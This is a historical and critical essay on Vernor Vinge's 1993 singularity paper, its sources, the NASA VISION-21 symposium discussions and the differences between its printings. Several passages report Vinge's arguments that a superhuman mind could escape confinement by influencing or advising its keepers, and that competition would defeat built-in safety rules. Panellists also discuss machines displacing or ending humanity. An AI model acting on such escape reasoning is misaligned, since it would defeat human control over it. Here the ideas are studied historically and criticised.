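# Vernor Vinge's 1993 singularity essay: the NASA symposium, the Whole Earth Review printing and the first responses

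## What Vinge argued in 1993 and where the idea came from

Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* is a short essay about the creation of minds greater than human. Vinge presented it in March 1993 at VISION-21, a symposium in Ohio that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He predicted that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon after. He called this event the singularity, the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and existing models of the future stop working. The word comes from mathematics. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, it means a point at which a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and no longer gives useful results.

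Vinge (1944–2024) was a mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. San Diego State University lists him on its faculty from 1972 to 2000. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates his reputation from *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a virtual world. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) shared a Hugo Award the year he gave the talk. The essay draws on both careers, and nine of the thirty numbered sources in the version printed in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the symposium's proceedings, are works of fiction.

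### The precursors

Vinge did not present the idea as wholly his own. The oldest passage he quotes is a sentence from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of the mathematician. In it, Ulam recalls a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in how people live. Humanity seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

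Ulam's sentence is thin support for a theory of superhuman machines. He mentions no thinking machines in it or just before it, where he quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science. He does describe von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata elsewhere in the obituary. The sentence is also a paraphrase, and Ulam does not make clear who used the word "singularity", so Vinge claims slightly more than Ulam reports when he writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". But Vinge recognized that von Neumann was, he thought, "still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He drew the same distinction in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary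 of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes. Both men expected an unknowable future, but Vinge expected it because technology would produce something smarter than humans.

The mechanism comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that one would be built in the twentieth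 century.

Good also had to explain how a machine as clever as a person would lead to one much cleverer. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because people can already make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomic, but he judged it "fairly probable", without giving a calculation, that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. Vinge makes the same jump with about as much support. He has "little doubt" that if human equivalence in a machine is possible at all, something more intelligent will follow shortly.

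Vinge credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway", but complains that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". This is a bit hard on Good, who raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant and asked whether a machine might feel pain. Vinge's long quotation also joins two passages from opposite ends of Good's paper and stops just short of the line in which Good predicts that the explosion will transform society "in an unimaginable way". Good also saw that the outcome would be unpredictable, but he gave the idea one sentence, while Vinge built his essay around it. Vinge also rejects Good's proviso about docility. In his view, such a machine would no more be humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

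By 1993 Vinge had been working on the idea for at least a decade. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he said he thought he had first used the term at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982, on a panel with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and several science-fiction writers. His opinion column in the magazine *Omni* followed in January 1983. On his website, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the column as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces its central passage, in which Vinge argues that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a point that nobody can see past, like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained that a novelist who sets a story more than a century ahead therefore needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough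 that the world stays intelligible.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids the difficulty by skipping the event. A few people come out of suspended animation after fifty million years and find the Earth empty. They consider and reject alien invasion, ecological collapse and nuclear war as explanations. The remaining explanation, which Raulerson (2013) quotes in the introduction to *Singularities*, is that the vanished people had reached "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", and those models are beyond the survivors' intelligence. The essay has almost the same definition but a very different timetable. In the novel people learn to increase human intelligence by 2200, while in the essay Vinge expects superhuman intelligence within the lifetime of most of his audience.

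### Four routes and a date

Vinge starts with four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large networks might "wake up", together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could reasonably call the users superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect itself. He treats the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one would be enough. This argument has some force, but less than the list suggests, because, as he says straight away, all the routes except the biological one depend in large part on better computer hardware.

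Vinge also bases his predicted date largely on hardware. He cites *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, for the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware over several decades, and expects greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this claim for thirty years, Vinge gives calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

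He doesn't show how he arrived at the window, and it fits poorly with other things he says. A hardware trend can be used to estimate when a computer will match the raw power of a brain, but not when somebody will know how to program it. Vinge expected the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts and experimentation", so he expected self-aware machines only after hardware had gone well past the brain. Yet he reports that the majority estimate at an August 1992 workshop was ten to forty years for hardware parity alone, or roughly 2002 to 2032. At the late end of that range, the window would close before the software work was done. The dates are an informed guess, and "I'll be surprised" expresses about the right level of confidence in them.

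### The runaway

Vinge argues that once such an intelligence exists, it will speed up progress. He sees no reason why that progress should not include making still more intelligent entities, in still less time. This is Good's intelligence explosion, extended from machines to superhuman minds of any origin. Like Good, Vinge does not try to show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

Vinge uses what he calls an analogy to describe the size of the change. Animals can adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because in natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator": a variation has to live or die before anything comes of it. Humans can run the trial in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. If people build something that runs such simulations much faster still, he reasons, the result will differ from the human past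 as much as humans differ from the lower animals. The comparison gives a reason to expect a large change, but not the rate of change he needs for "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He writes that he has "only analogies to point to" for the months or days after the event, and his source for a version in which everything changes within hours is fiction, Greg Bear's "Blood Music".

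Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he expected "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation led them to the unknowable within a few decades.

Vinge lists symptoms of an approaching singularity, which readers can use to check his prediction. Automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, until truly productive work belonged to a shrinking elite and the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Radical ideas would also become commonplace sooner. He says that when he began writing, an idea could take decades to spread through the culture, and by 1993 it took more like eighteen months, though he allows that he might just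 be losing his imagination with age. The singularity itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, who would believe they had only been adjusting some parameters.

### How it might fail to happen

Vinge begins his next section with "Well, maybe it won't happen at all", and describes what that would look like. He names two well-known opponents of machine minds. The physicist Roger Penrose held that human thought involves something no computation can reproduce, and the philosopher John Searle held that running a program is not enough for understanding. Vinge answers neither of them, but reports that participants in the August 1992 workshop at the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological tissue. The workshop was titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", and he concedes that it drew few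 sceptics.

He takes the hardware doubts more seriously. Some at the workshop thought that the largest computers of 1992 were at least a thousandth as powerful as the brain. Others suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge gives no doubling time for computing power, but if it doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about fifteen years and closing the larger one about fifty. Even the higher estimate of the brain's power would then only delay the singularity to the 2040s.

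Vinge concluded that the singularity might never come. He assumed that chips were becoming so complex that designers would need to automate their design work to keep hardware improving at the same pace. If they could not, progress in hardware would level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers and superb signal processing, but no machine would ever wake up. He thought this period would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had forecast in 1969. Stent had himself written that the development of transhuman intelligence would break his forecast.

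### Why he thought nobody could stop or contain it

Vinge argued that if the singularity is possible, competition will make it happen, even if every government understands and fears the danger. Each advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first. This step relies less on analogy than any other in the essay, since it concerns incentives and requires no view about minds. But Vinge simply asserts that the advantage is always too great to forgo, and the only prohibition he discusses is the fictional one in Frank Herbert's *Dune*. He does not consider whether states could agree on a ban and verify it.

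He then turned to safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, had agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming and proposed confining them with physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge doubted that physical barriers would work, because a mind running vastly faster than its keepers would have years, by its own clock, to influence them. He again used the competition argument against built-in rules. Rules strict enough to be safe, he argued, would make a machine less able, and rivals would prefer the unrestricted kind.

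Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity," a human-level mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity," a mind different in kind. He asks the reader to imagine speeding up a dog's mind enormously, and he doubts that even "a thousand years of doggy living" would produce one human insight. His doubt about confinement involves only weak superhumanity, and readers can test it by imagining themselves as the prisoner. His claim that the future is unknowable depends much more on strong superhumanity, and the dog example is nearly all he offers in support of that idea. He admits it is hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like.

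Vinge wrote that things could get "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening. He pointed to how people treat animals, and imagined human-equivalent minds serving as components inside larger ones, some doing nothing but signal processing. As consolation, he offered a rule he remembered Good proposing in the 1960s: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He could not find where Good had published it, and used his source list to ask readers for help.

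### Intelligence amplification

Vinge thought people could not prevent the singularity but could influence how it began. That hope led him to the human options on his list. He called raising human ability through computers, networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought it was already happening without most of its developers noticing. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

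Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He made a reasonable engineering argument that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", so adding to a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He supported this with "conjectural precedent" from biology, citing A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and Lynn Margulis's view that mutualism drives evolution.

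The projects he proposed were mostly modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, decision-support systems that took guidance from the user as well as giving it, and software that let a group work as a "combination organism". He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did. Other proposals involved connecting computers to the nervous system. He wrote that a brain link carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients, while a connection through the optic nerve might carry a million but would need electrodes placed with extreme precision. He even suggested giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

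Good had also expected the best intellectual feats to come from close partnerships of people and machines, and he too used chess as his example. But he expected this to last only until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, whereas Vinge thought the partnership could itself become the superhuman intelligence.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would also prove safer, but he reports that it did not. He writes of his proposals that "about all I am sure of is that they should be considered". One of his informal reviewers had told him that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge accepted that, because humans carry millions of years of deadly competition with them, a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This weakens the most natural reason for preferring IA, that people would remain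 part of whatever came next.

### Beyond good and evil

The last part of the essay supposes that everything goes well: humans become their own successors, those who choose to stay as they are are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. Vinge finds even this outcome disturbing. He argues that a mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with its original self. He also expects strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech, and to copy and merge parts of themselves, so that the size of a self could change to suit the problem.

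From this he concludes that "the classical frame of good and evil" will not fit the new era. Ordinary morality, he says, assumes separate, unchanging minds connected only by a narrow channel, and that assumption fails if minds can merge. But the premise that minds can merge is a detailed forecast about what follows the singularity, an event he defines by the failure of forecasts. He says he has "just the glimmerings" of a replacement ethics, which he sees in Good's rule about inferiors and perhaps in rules that would distinguish self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them. He does not expect everything people care about to disappear, because knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He closes with the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea that God is what mind becomes once it has grown past human comprehension.

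## The VISION-21 symposium and the first responses to the talk

Vinge gave his paper on 30 March 1993, in an Ohio hotel, to an audience made up mostly of aerospace engineers. VISION-21, a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, was hosting its second symposium. The first, in April 1990, was titled "Space Travel for the Next Millennium", and NASA published its proceedings in 1991. Its speakers stayed fairly close to the centre's usual work. In *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids*, Sercel (1990) speculated about human activity in space in the late twenty-first century, while Haloulakos and Boehmer (1990) covered nuclear rocket stages, crewed missions to Mars and far-future propulsion. For the 1993 symposium, the committee built its programme around computing and invited Vinge, a novelist, among others.

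### Why a NASA centre invited a novelist

Marc Millis, who worked on propulsion at Lewis, explained the group's reasoning in the opening paper of NASA's 1993 proceedings. He borrowed a chart from R. Foster's 1986 business book *Innovation* that plots a technology's progress against the effort put into it. The curve is S-shaped. Early effort achieves little, then a breakthrough brings fast progress, and further effort achieves almost nothing once the technology nears its physical limits. Further progress requires a new technology, which starts at the bottom of its own curve, as steamships did when sail had reached its limits.

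Millis was mainly worried about institutions near the top of the curve. An organisation that has grown up with one technology is full of experts in it, and so lacks expertise in the alternatives when it most needs them. It prefers to refine what it has, and outsiders often build the replacement. He wrote that nobody invented the transistor by mastering vacuum tubes. He wanted VISION-21 to be a place inside Lewis where people could discuss ideas too undeveloped for a formal proposal. At the group's smaller forums, listeners filled in a worksheet that made them list what was positive and interesting about an idea before listing its weaknesses. Millis admitted that none of this had yet produced a breakthrough.

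Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, complained that researchers were "being told" their work must put a product on the market within three years or face cancellation. He thought visionaries had become "an endangered species". He also argued that great advances often come from people who cross into another discipline. His example was the structure of DNA, which he credited to a physicist and two crystallographers.

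The committee therefore chose keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose hardware estimates Vinge relied on, had also been among the first to propose several uses of tethers for transport in orbit. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center worked on both remotely operated robots and Mars. Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality, worked on it as both art and science. Vinge's second field was fiction, so his novels helped qualify him, and the committee need not have known or shared his views on superhuman intelligence. It may have helped that Landis also writes science fiction, as The Planetary Society's *Geoffrey Landis* notes, but the committee did not record who proposed Vinge.

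### The programme and the audience

The organisers publicised the symposium on Usenet, a network of public discussion groups that carried much online debate before the web. The first call for papers, Schilling's (1992) *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium*, appeared on 11 November in groups for computer graphics and robotics. It advertised "visions of applying cyberspace, virtual reality, and interdisciplinary science" to space propulsion, power and communication. It described Vinge as the author of *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and did not mention machines more intelligent than people.

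Schilling had announced Moravec, Vinge, Stoker, the NASA project manager John Dalton and Richard Voss, an IBM researcher who worked on practical uses of fractal geometry, as speakers. By 31 December, when the organisers posted a second call, Chen's (1992) *CONF*, Krueger had replaced Voss on the list. The title had also gained the words "& Virtual Reality", which the organisers later dropped. Dalton became the banquet speaker and left no written paper.

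The symposium ran for two days, 30 and 31 March, at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. (NASA's catalogue record places it at the Lewis centre, but the foreword to the proceedings and the first call both name the hotel.) The printed attendee list has 75 names, but it begins at the letter D and omits the general chairman, Sheila Bailey, so the real number was somewhat higher. About fifty of those listed worked for NASA or its contractors. Moravec is the only one listed at a robotics or AI laboratory, so few attendees could have tested Vinge's claims about machine intelligence against their own research.

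They were used to large speculations, though, so a prediction that the human era would end within a few decades was less startling here than it would have been at most engineering conferences. The thirteen contributed papers ranged from ordinary engineering, such as Ken Davidian's plan for software to simulate rocket engines, to much more speculative proposals. Harry Wykes described space habitats assembled from beads and blocks, up to a rotating "hive" 1,500 feet across that would house 12,000 people. Scott Galloway proposed an organisation to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way. "Utility Fog", by J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University, described an all-purpose material made of microscopic robots.

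### The discussion session with Vinge

Each keynote speaker also led a smaller session. Tim Sarver-Verhey of Lewis took notes at Vinge's session, and they fill less than a page of NASA's proceedings. The first topic was powerful machines as tools for artists, which Vinge discussed with Rob Fisher, an artist at Carnegie Mellon University who used computers to design very large architectural pieces. Fisher offered his own work as an example of the partnership between people and machines that Vinge had recommended in his talk, and described how he used solid modelling while making a sculpture. Vinge agreed and mentioned similar work by others.

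Sarver-Verhey and Peter Michaels, also of Lewis, then turned the conversation to the Internet as an example of a relationship people already had with computers. Someone suggested that a split might open between the general public and the universities, government and industry that were coming to depend on networks. Vinge and Michaels answered that public access was growing, and cited the Cleveland Freenet as a local example.

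Both topics come from Vinge's proposals for intelligence amplification, which covered art as well as the Internet. So the session's participants discussed the most practical part of his argument and, as far as Sarver-Verhey recorded, did not address extinction or the thirty-year forecast.

That is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks. Sarver-Verhey did not record how many people came (Stoker's session drew about six people), how long they talked, or what he left out. He also took part, and about half of his summary covers an exchange he helped start. Nobody published an account of the questions after the talk itself, when an objection to the main claim would most naturally have come.

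### "Pigs in Cyberspace"

Moravec, another keynote speaker, also expected machines to overtake people. His invited paper, which he had already written as *The Universal Robot* (1991), used more arithmetic than Vinge's to support this prediction. He compared the circuits of the human retina with computer-vision programs that do a similar job, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations per second. For the whole brain, he scaled this up to ten trillion per second, or about ten thousand of the Cray 2 supercomputers of the day. Computing power had been growing about a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected the hardware to match the brain in less than fifty years. He described four generations of robots, one per decade, starting after 2000 with machines that had the brain power of a reptile and ending in the 2030s with machines that could reason and had most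 human abilities.

On the second day Moravec led a workshop called "Pigs in Cyberspace", named after the Muppets' "Pigs in Space". He had written the text ten months earlier, although it looks like a reply to Vinge. *Hans Moravec's Speech* (Asbahr, 1992), posted to Usenet in October, has the text with the date May 1992 and a note from Moravec that he wrote it for a talk to librarians. Elon University traces it to the 1992 conference of the Library and Information Technology Association in Chicago. The magazine *Extropy* printed it as *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1993) in the same month as the symposium.

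Moravec begins with robots spreading through space. Once they run out of empty territory, they compete by making better use of the matter they already have, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe is a useful computation. He estimates how much room this would leave. A human mind with a simulated body and surroundings might take 10^18 bits, and a city of a million such people 10^24. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the 10^56 atoms of the solar system could hold 10^30 of these cities. (For the visible universe he gives 10^51 cities, but his own figures come to 10^52.)

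He then asks how people would fare there. He imagines someone who lives more and more through remote and simulated bodies, and whose failing brain is replaced piece by piece with electronics. This person could live in the computer network but would need a simulated body, because people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate. The artificial minds around them would not need one. Moravec compares the human to a deep-sea diver plodding among acrobatic dolphins. Everyone in this world has to earn memory and processing time, so humans would be tempted to drop the simulated body, and then to buy replacements for parts of their own thinking, until what remained "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

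This is the kind of detailed forecast that Vinge thought the singularity made impossible. Yet both men expected unmodified humans to fall behind, and Millis, who took the notes, combined their ideas. He described the workshop's premise as machines becoming more intelligent than their makers, and added that Vinge had called this a "Technological Singularity" the day before. Apart from Sarver-Verhey's notes of the same symposium, this is the earliest dated record of another participant using Vinge's term. But Millis placed the event between 2030 and 2050, which is Moravec's timetable and overlaps Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 only at 2030.

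According to Millis, Moravec assumed that machines would keep a competitive drive because people would have designed them to win markets. Participants challenged this assumption, asking whether such an instinct would survive in minds that were beyond human comprehension or practically immortal. Some wondered whether intelligence has a limit, and whether a vast collective mind might bog down like a bureaucracy. Others suggested that the machines might become addicted to pleasures they gave themselves, and so be harmless to everyone else. The group also discussed whether murder would mean the same thing if people had back-up copies.

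These were sensible objections to a claim about instinct, and they explored the consequences of superhuman intelligence further than anything Sarver-Verhey recorded in Vinge's own session. All of them, though, accepted for the sake of argument that the machines would exist. Millis summed up the session as "much philosophical discussion". He named no speaker except Moravec, so it is impossible to tell whether one person or several raised the doubts, or whether Vinge was present.

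### The closing panel

The four keynote speakers came together for a final panel to discuss written questions from participants. NASA printed a transcript, which is the best evidence of how people argued about the idea in person, though Landis, the moderator, chose the questions.

After some talk about whether simulated worlds could pass for real ones, Landis asked what purpose in life computers smarter than people would have. "Competing against each other," Moravec answered. Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said "competing against us", and Moravec agreed that people would be "out of the game". He expected companies to automate until everyone from the president to the sales force was a machine. The companies' taxes would support humanity in retirement. At first the companies would compete for human customers' money, which they would need to buy land and materials. Later they would compete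 for territory in space, and people would become a very small part of their business.

Krueger did not see why they would compete. Existing corporations, he said, were so interlocked that pure competition had disappeared. Moravec replied that cooperation suits companies in a closed market, where one firm's gain is nearly always another's loss. On a frontier, he said, whoever spreads fastest comes to dominate. Krueger then objected that computers have no drive to reproduce. Moravec said they would not need one, because the companies that expanded most would end up dominant regardless of motive, provided there was some variation among them, which random numbers could supply.

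This argument is better than the one Millis had written down at the workshop because it relies on selection, not on an inherited instinct. Krueger was still unconvinced, and suspected that machines would cooperate and stagnate unless people programmed them to compete. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably be those whose makers had a reason to make them competitive. This fits his paper's argument that competition makes the singularity unavoidable. He added that the rivalry might look strange to animals like us, and gave the example of bacteria, which share their successes by exchanging genes. Neither he nor Moravec addressed the possibility that cooperating machines might agree to stop any one of them from expanding, which would remove the selection that Moravec's argument needs.

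Landis next asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. This is a difficult question for Vinge, whose paper barely explains the step. Vinge suggested using "design" in a weaker sense. If designing something means understanding it as well as one understands a cabinet or a television, he said, it can't be done. But he said developers of the largest software systems were already using existing tools to generate partial solutions, picking the promising ones with other tools and their own gut feeling, and doing more of whatever worked. The makers of even a human-level mind would not understand it, he said, any more than parents fully understand their children.

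Moravec supported this with an example from robotics. In the 1970s programmers wrote vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. Once computers were about a hundred times more powerful, the best programs had several thousand settings, and an outer program tuned them automatically by testing the results. Together, the two answers make a stronger case than the paper does that a superhuman mind could be created, because they show that builders can improve a system without understanding it. They don't show that this kind of search would reach superhuman intelligence.

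Landis then asked why such programs would become smarter and not just faster. Moravec thought the difference mattered little, since a faster mind can finish larger problems in the time available. Krueger noted that people describe intelligence in terms of speed, as when they call someone "quick". Landis countered that Einstein's theory of relativity would have been just as impressive if it had taken him fifty years. Krueger replied that Einstein had still developed it before anybody else.

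An audience member then asked how people would recognise a higher intelligence, and what they would do about it. "We would kill it," said Krueger. Moravec thought it would outcompete people, for instance in business. The questioner objected that the first adding machine was also faster than a person at one task, and that the panel was still "talking about speed, not intelligence". He or she argued that people could no more conceive of a greater intelligence than a rose bush could understand the deer eating it.

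The questioner was drawing Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity without using his terms. Moravec answered that any practical test would settle the matter. He said that if the test is chess, the machine that wins is the more intelligent one, and that a search can find cleverer methods as well as faster ones. Krueger described a program by the computer artist Karl Sims that generated images and learned from the viewer's choices. He thought one could add a model of the viewer's taste, then a demand for originality, and get something that competed with human artists. Both replies make sense for abilities that people can judge, but the questioner was asking about those they can't. Vinge did not join in, although he had told the symposium that the best guesses about the future would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

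### Where we want to go

The panel moved on to research funding and how new technologies get from the laboratory into use. Stoker brought the discussion back to where people wanted to end up. If they were going to build machines within fifty years "that are going to put us out of business", she asked, "is that where we want to be?"

Krueger said people would always invent new tasks for themselves. But he also said there was a competition to reach "this place you don't want to go", and Stoker interrupted him as he began to say what happens "if you don't get there first". By Moravec's measure, she said, a more intelligent machine is one that puts you out of business, so people were on "a collision course". Krueger pointed out that people had already conceded strength to the ox and arithmetic to the calculator without much harm. Moravec expected a return to the free time of hunter-gatherers,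 with robots in place of the land. Stoker asked him about having infinite free time when machines were more intelligent at everything, and Moravec said the machines would "just become part of the landscape".

Krueger's examples don't answer Stoker's objection, because people who lost one kind of work to an ox or a calculator could turn to another, and she was asking about machines that were better at everything. Landis then closed by asking each panellist which technology they would wish for. Vinge asked for cheap transport to low Earth orbit. Although his paper had warned of extinction, he did not answer Stoker, and nobody on the panel brought up extinction.

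None of the four speakers denied that superhuman machines were possible, and they argued about the consequences with some care. But nobody on the panel used the word "singularity" or discussed Vinge's dates, and Stoker's fifty years sound more like Moravec's forecast than Vinge's. The participants took the general prospect seriously but did not treat Vinge's version as a distinct claim to accept or reject. The lack of outright denial is hard to interpret, since Millis had asked the audience in his opening remarks to listen "not as a master searching for things to fix".

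The organisers themselves returned to space propulsion. In 1996 NASA set up a programme at Lewis to look for entirely new ways of travelling through space, including faster-than-light travel if physics allowed it. Millis (1998), in *NASA Breakthrough Propulsion Physics Program*, credited the lessons of VISION-21 and reused the S-curve, this time with the rocket near the top.

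## How the essay was printed and copied

Vinge's paper appeared in print twice around the end of 1993. NASA included it in the symposium proceedings, Conference Publication 10129, which is dated 1993 with no month. *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian quarterly, ran a revised version on pages 88 to 95 of its Winter issue, no. 81. A transcription of that version in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) is dated 10 December 1993. The two texts differ in enough small ways that readers can often tell which one a later copy or quotation came from.

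### Stewart Brand's invitation

The magazine descended from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Stewart Brand started in 1968 to recommend books, suppliers and equipment to people who wanted to do things for themselves. Brand's statement of purpose, which Whole Earth Review was still quoting to new readers twenty years later, began "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." A non-profit company published the magazine without advertising. In its Summer issue, Whole Earth Review (1993) gave its circulation as 22,586 by subscription and 12,888 on newsstands. The total of about 35,000 copies was far more than the number of people who could have heard the talk.

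The magazine's readers were used to a variety of subjects. The contents list of the Winter issue (Whole Earth Review, 1993) starts with articles on child abuse, then covers corporate reform, French farming, schools and a mechanical pencil.

Brand introduced Vinge's article. He wrote that the idea had "haunted" him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. He had invited Vinge to write about it for a recent issue that Brand guest-edited. Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject, and later revised it and sent it in.

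Brand had guest-edited no. 79, Summer 1993. Its cover names him, and in the Fall issue Whole Earth Review's regular editor, Howard Rheingold, thanked him for taking over while Rheingold finished a book. No. 79 is dated 12 June, and Vinge gave his talk on 30 March, so his reply reached Brand at most about ten weeks before publication. The article appeared in neither that issue nor the next. Brand had asked Vinge because of a novel, not because he had come across the essay through NASA. Vinge happened to have the paper ready and had not written it for the magazine.

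Brand's endorsement is narrower than it sounds. He was persuaded that the accelerating pace of technology was already distorting institutions and expectations, "whether or not" a metaphorical event horizon lay ahead. He did not mention superhuman intelligence, which Vinge considered the essence of the idea. Someone who read only the introduction would have taken the idea to be closer to Ulam's sentence about von Neumann.

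"Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" by William H. Calvin directly followed Vinge's article. Calvin's *CV* (2021) lists posts in physiology and neurological surgery at the University of Washington. The title and position of his article suggest it was a companion piece, which would make it the first printed response to the essay, more than four years before the 1998 debate.

### What changed between the printings

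Vinge called the two versions "slightly different", and most of the changes are cuts. The title lost its first two words and its subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". The magazine version also drops some of his qualifications. In the NASA text he writes "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge of change", and he bases his forecast "largely" on the trend in hardware. The magazine has "We are on the edge of change" and omits "largely". But another edit weakened a claim. Vinge had written that "most" speculations about superintelligence imagine a mind that is merely fast, and the magazine has "many".

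Other cuts removed steps in the argument. In the NASA text, a confined mind gets out by thinking of "helpful advice" that would "incidentally set you free". The magazine has only "a way to escape", which doesn't specify the method. In the NASA text, Vinge also admits that a dog's mind might do better if somebody "cleverly rewired" it before speeding it up. The magazine omits this, although it is the nearest he comes to suggesting how a fast mind might become one that is different in kind.

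The magazine version also omits the passage on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules that make the robots in his stories protect and obey people. Vinge had doubted that such rules would survive competition, but he called the dream "a wonderful one" and imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods". It also cuts Good's rule about how to treat inferiors, which Vinge calls the "Meta-Golden Rule". Both passages allowed for some kindness from superhuman minds, so the magazine text is a little bleaker.

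The magazine cut the discussion of the Internet most heavily. In the NASA text, which is on his university web page, Vinge writes that the network "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He adds that computer systems would already break under their own complexity without the Usenet "group mind", meaning the help that system administrators got from one another in its discussion groups. This was his most concrete example of people and a network already working as a unit. He also warns that a network waking up along with all of humanity could be a nightmare. The magazine omits all of this but keeps his claims that the Internet was progressing fastest, that people underestimated it, and that it resembled Lynn Margulis's vision of the biosphere as a data processor. The cut is odd because the magazine's Summer issue had reprinted a discussion from The WELL, an early online community.

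Brand remarked that he knew of no other technical paper with so many references to science fiction. By then, the fiction had been moved to a separate list. The copy of Vinge's article on Hans Moravec's website has twelve numbered references, all non-fiction, and an unnumbered list of "other sources" that includes all the stories and novels, so readers could no longer see which point each story supported.

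That second list also includes "Runaround", Asimov's 1942 story about the laws of robotics, which is neither mentioned in the magazine text nor included in the NASA list. Somebody must have added the reference while the article still discussed the laws, before that passage was cut. Vinge may have cut it himself in a later draft, or an editor at the magazine may have done it.

### The missing sentence

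The essay's best-known words are in its abstract: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The next sentence is "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Both sentences are in the NASA proceedings but not in the transcription of the magazine article or the copy on Moravec's site.

Those two copies should count as one piece of evidence. They break the same words in the same places ("predic ted", "nat ure", "mi ght"), so they almost certainly come from a single electronic file. The magazine could also have printed the sentence as a heading or pull quote that no transcriber kept. A 2013 anthology reprint of the magazine text has no abstract either, so the magazine probably never printed one.

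If so, the quotation spread from the NASA version, and probably from its online copies, since few people would have had the proceedings. A 1998 collection of comments on Vinge's idea is consistent with this. The contribution after the novelist David Brin's (Brin, 1998) opens with "Within thirty years". It is apparently by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, because Vinge remarks in his reply that Broderick started with a quotation from the 1993 essay.

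Vinge also sounds more confident in the abstract than in the body of the essay, where he writes "I believe" and "I'll be surprised" and spends a long paragraph on how the singularity might never happen. Anyone who quotes only the abstract leaves out these qualifications. Magazine readers could find the thirty-year forecast only in the body, where it follows the words "I believe".

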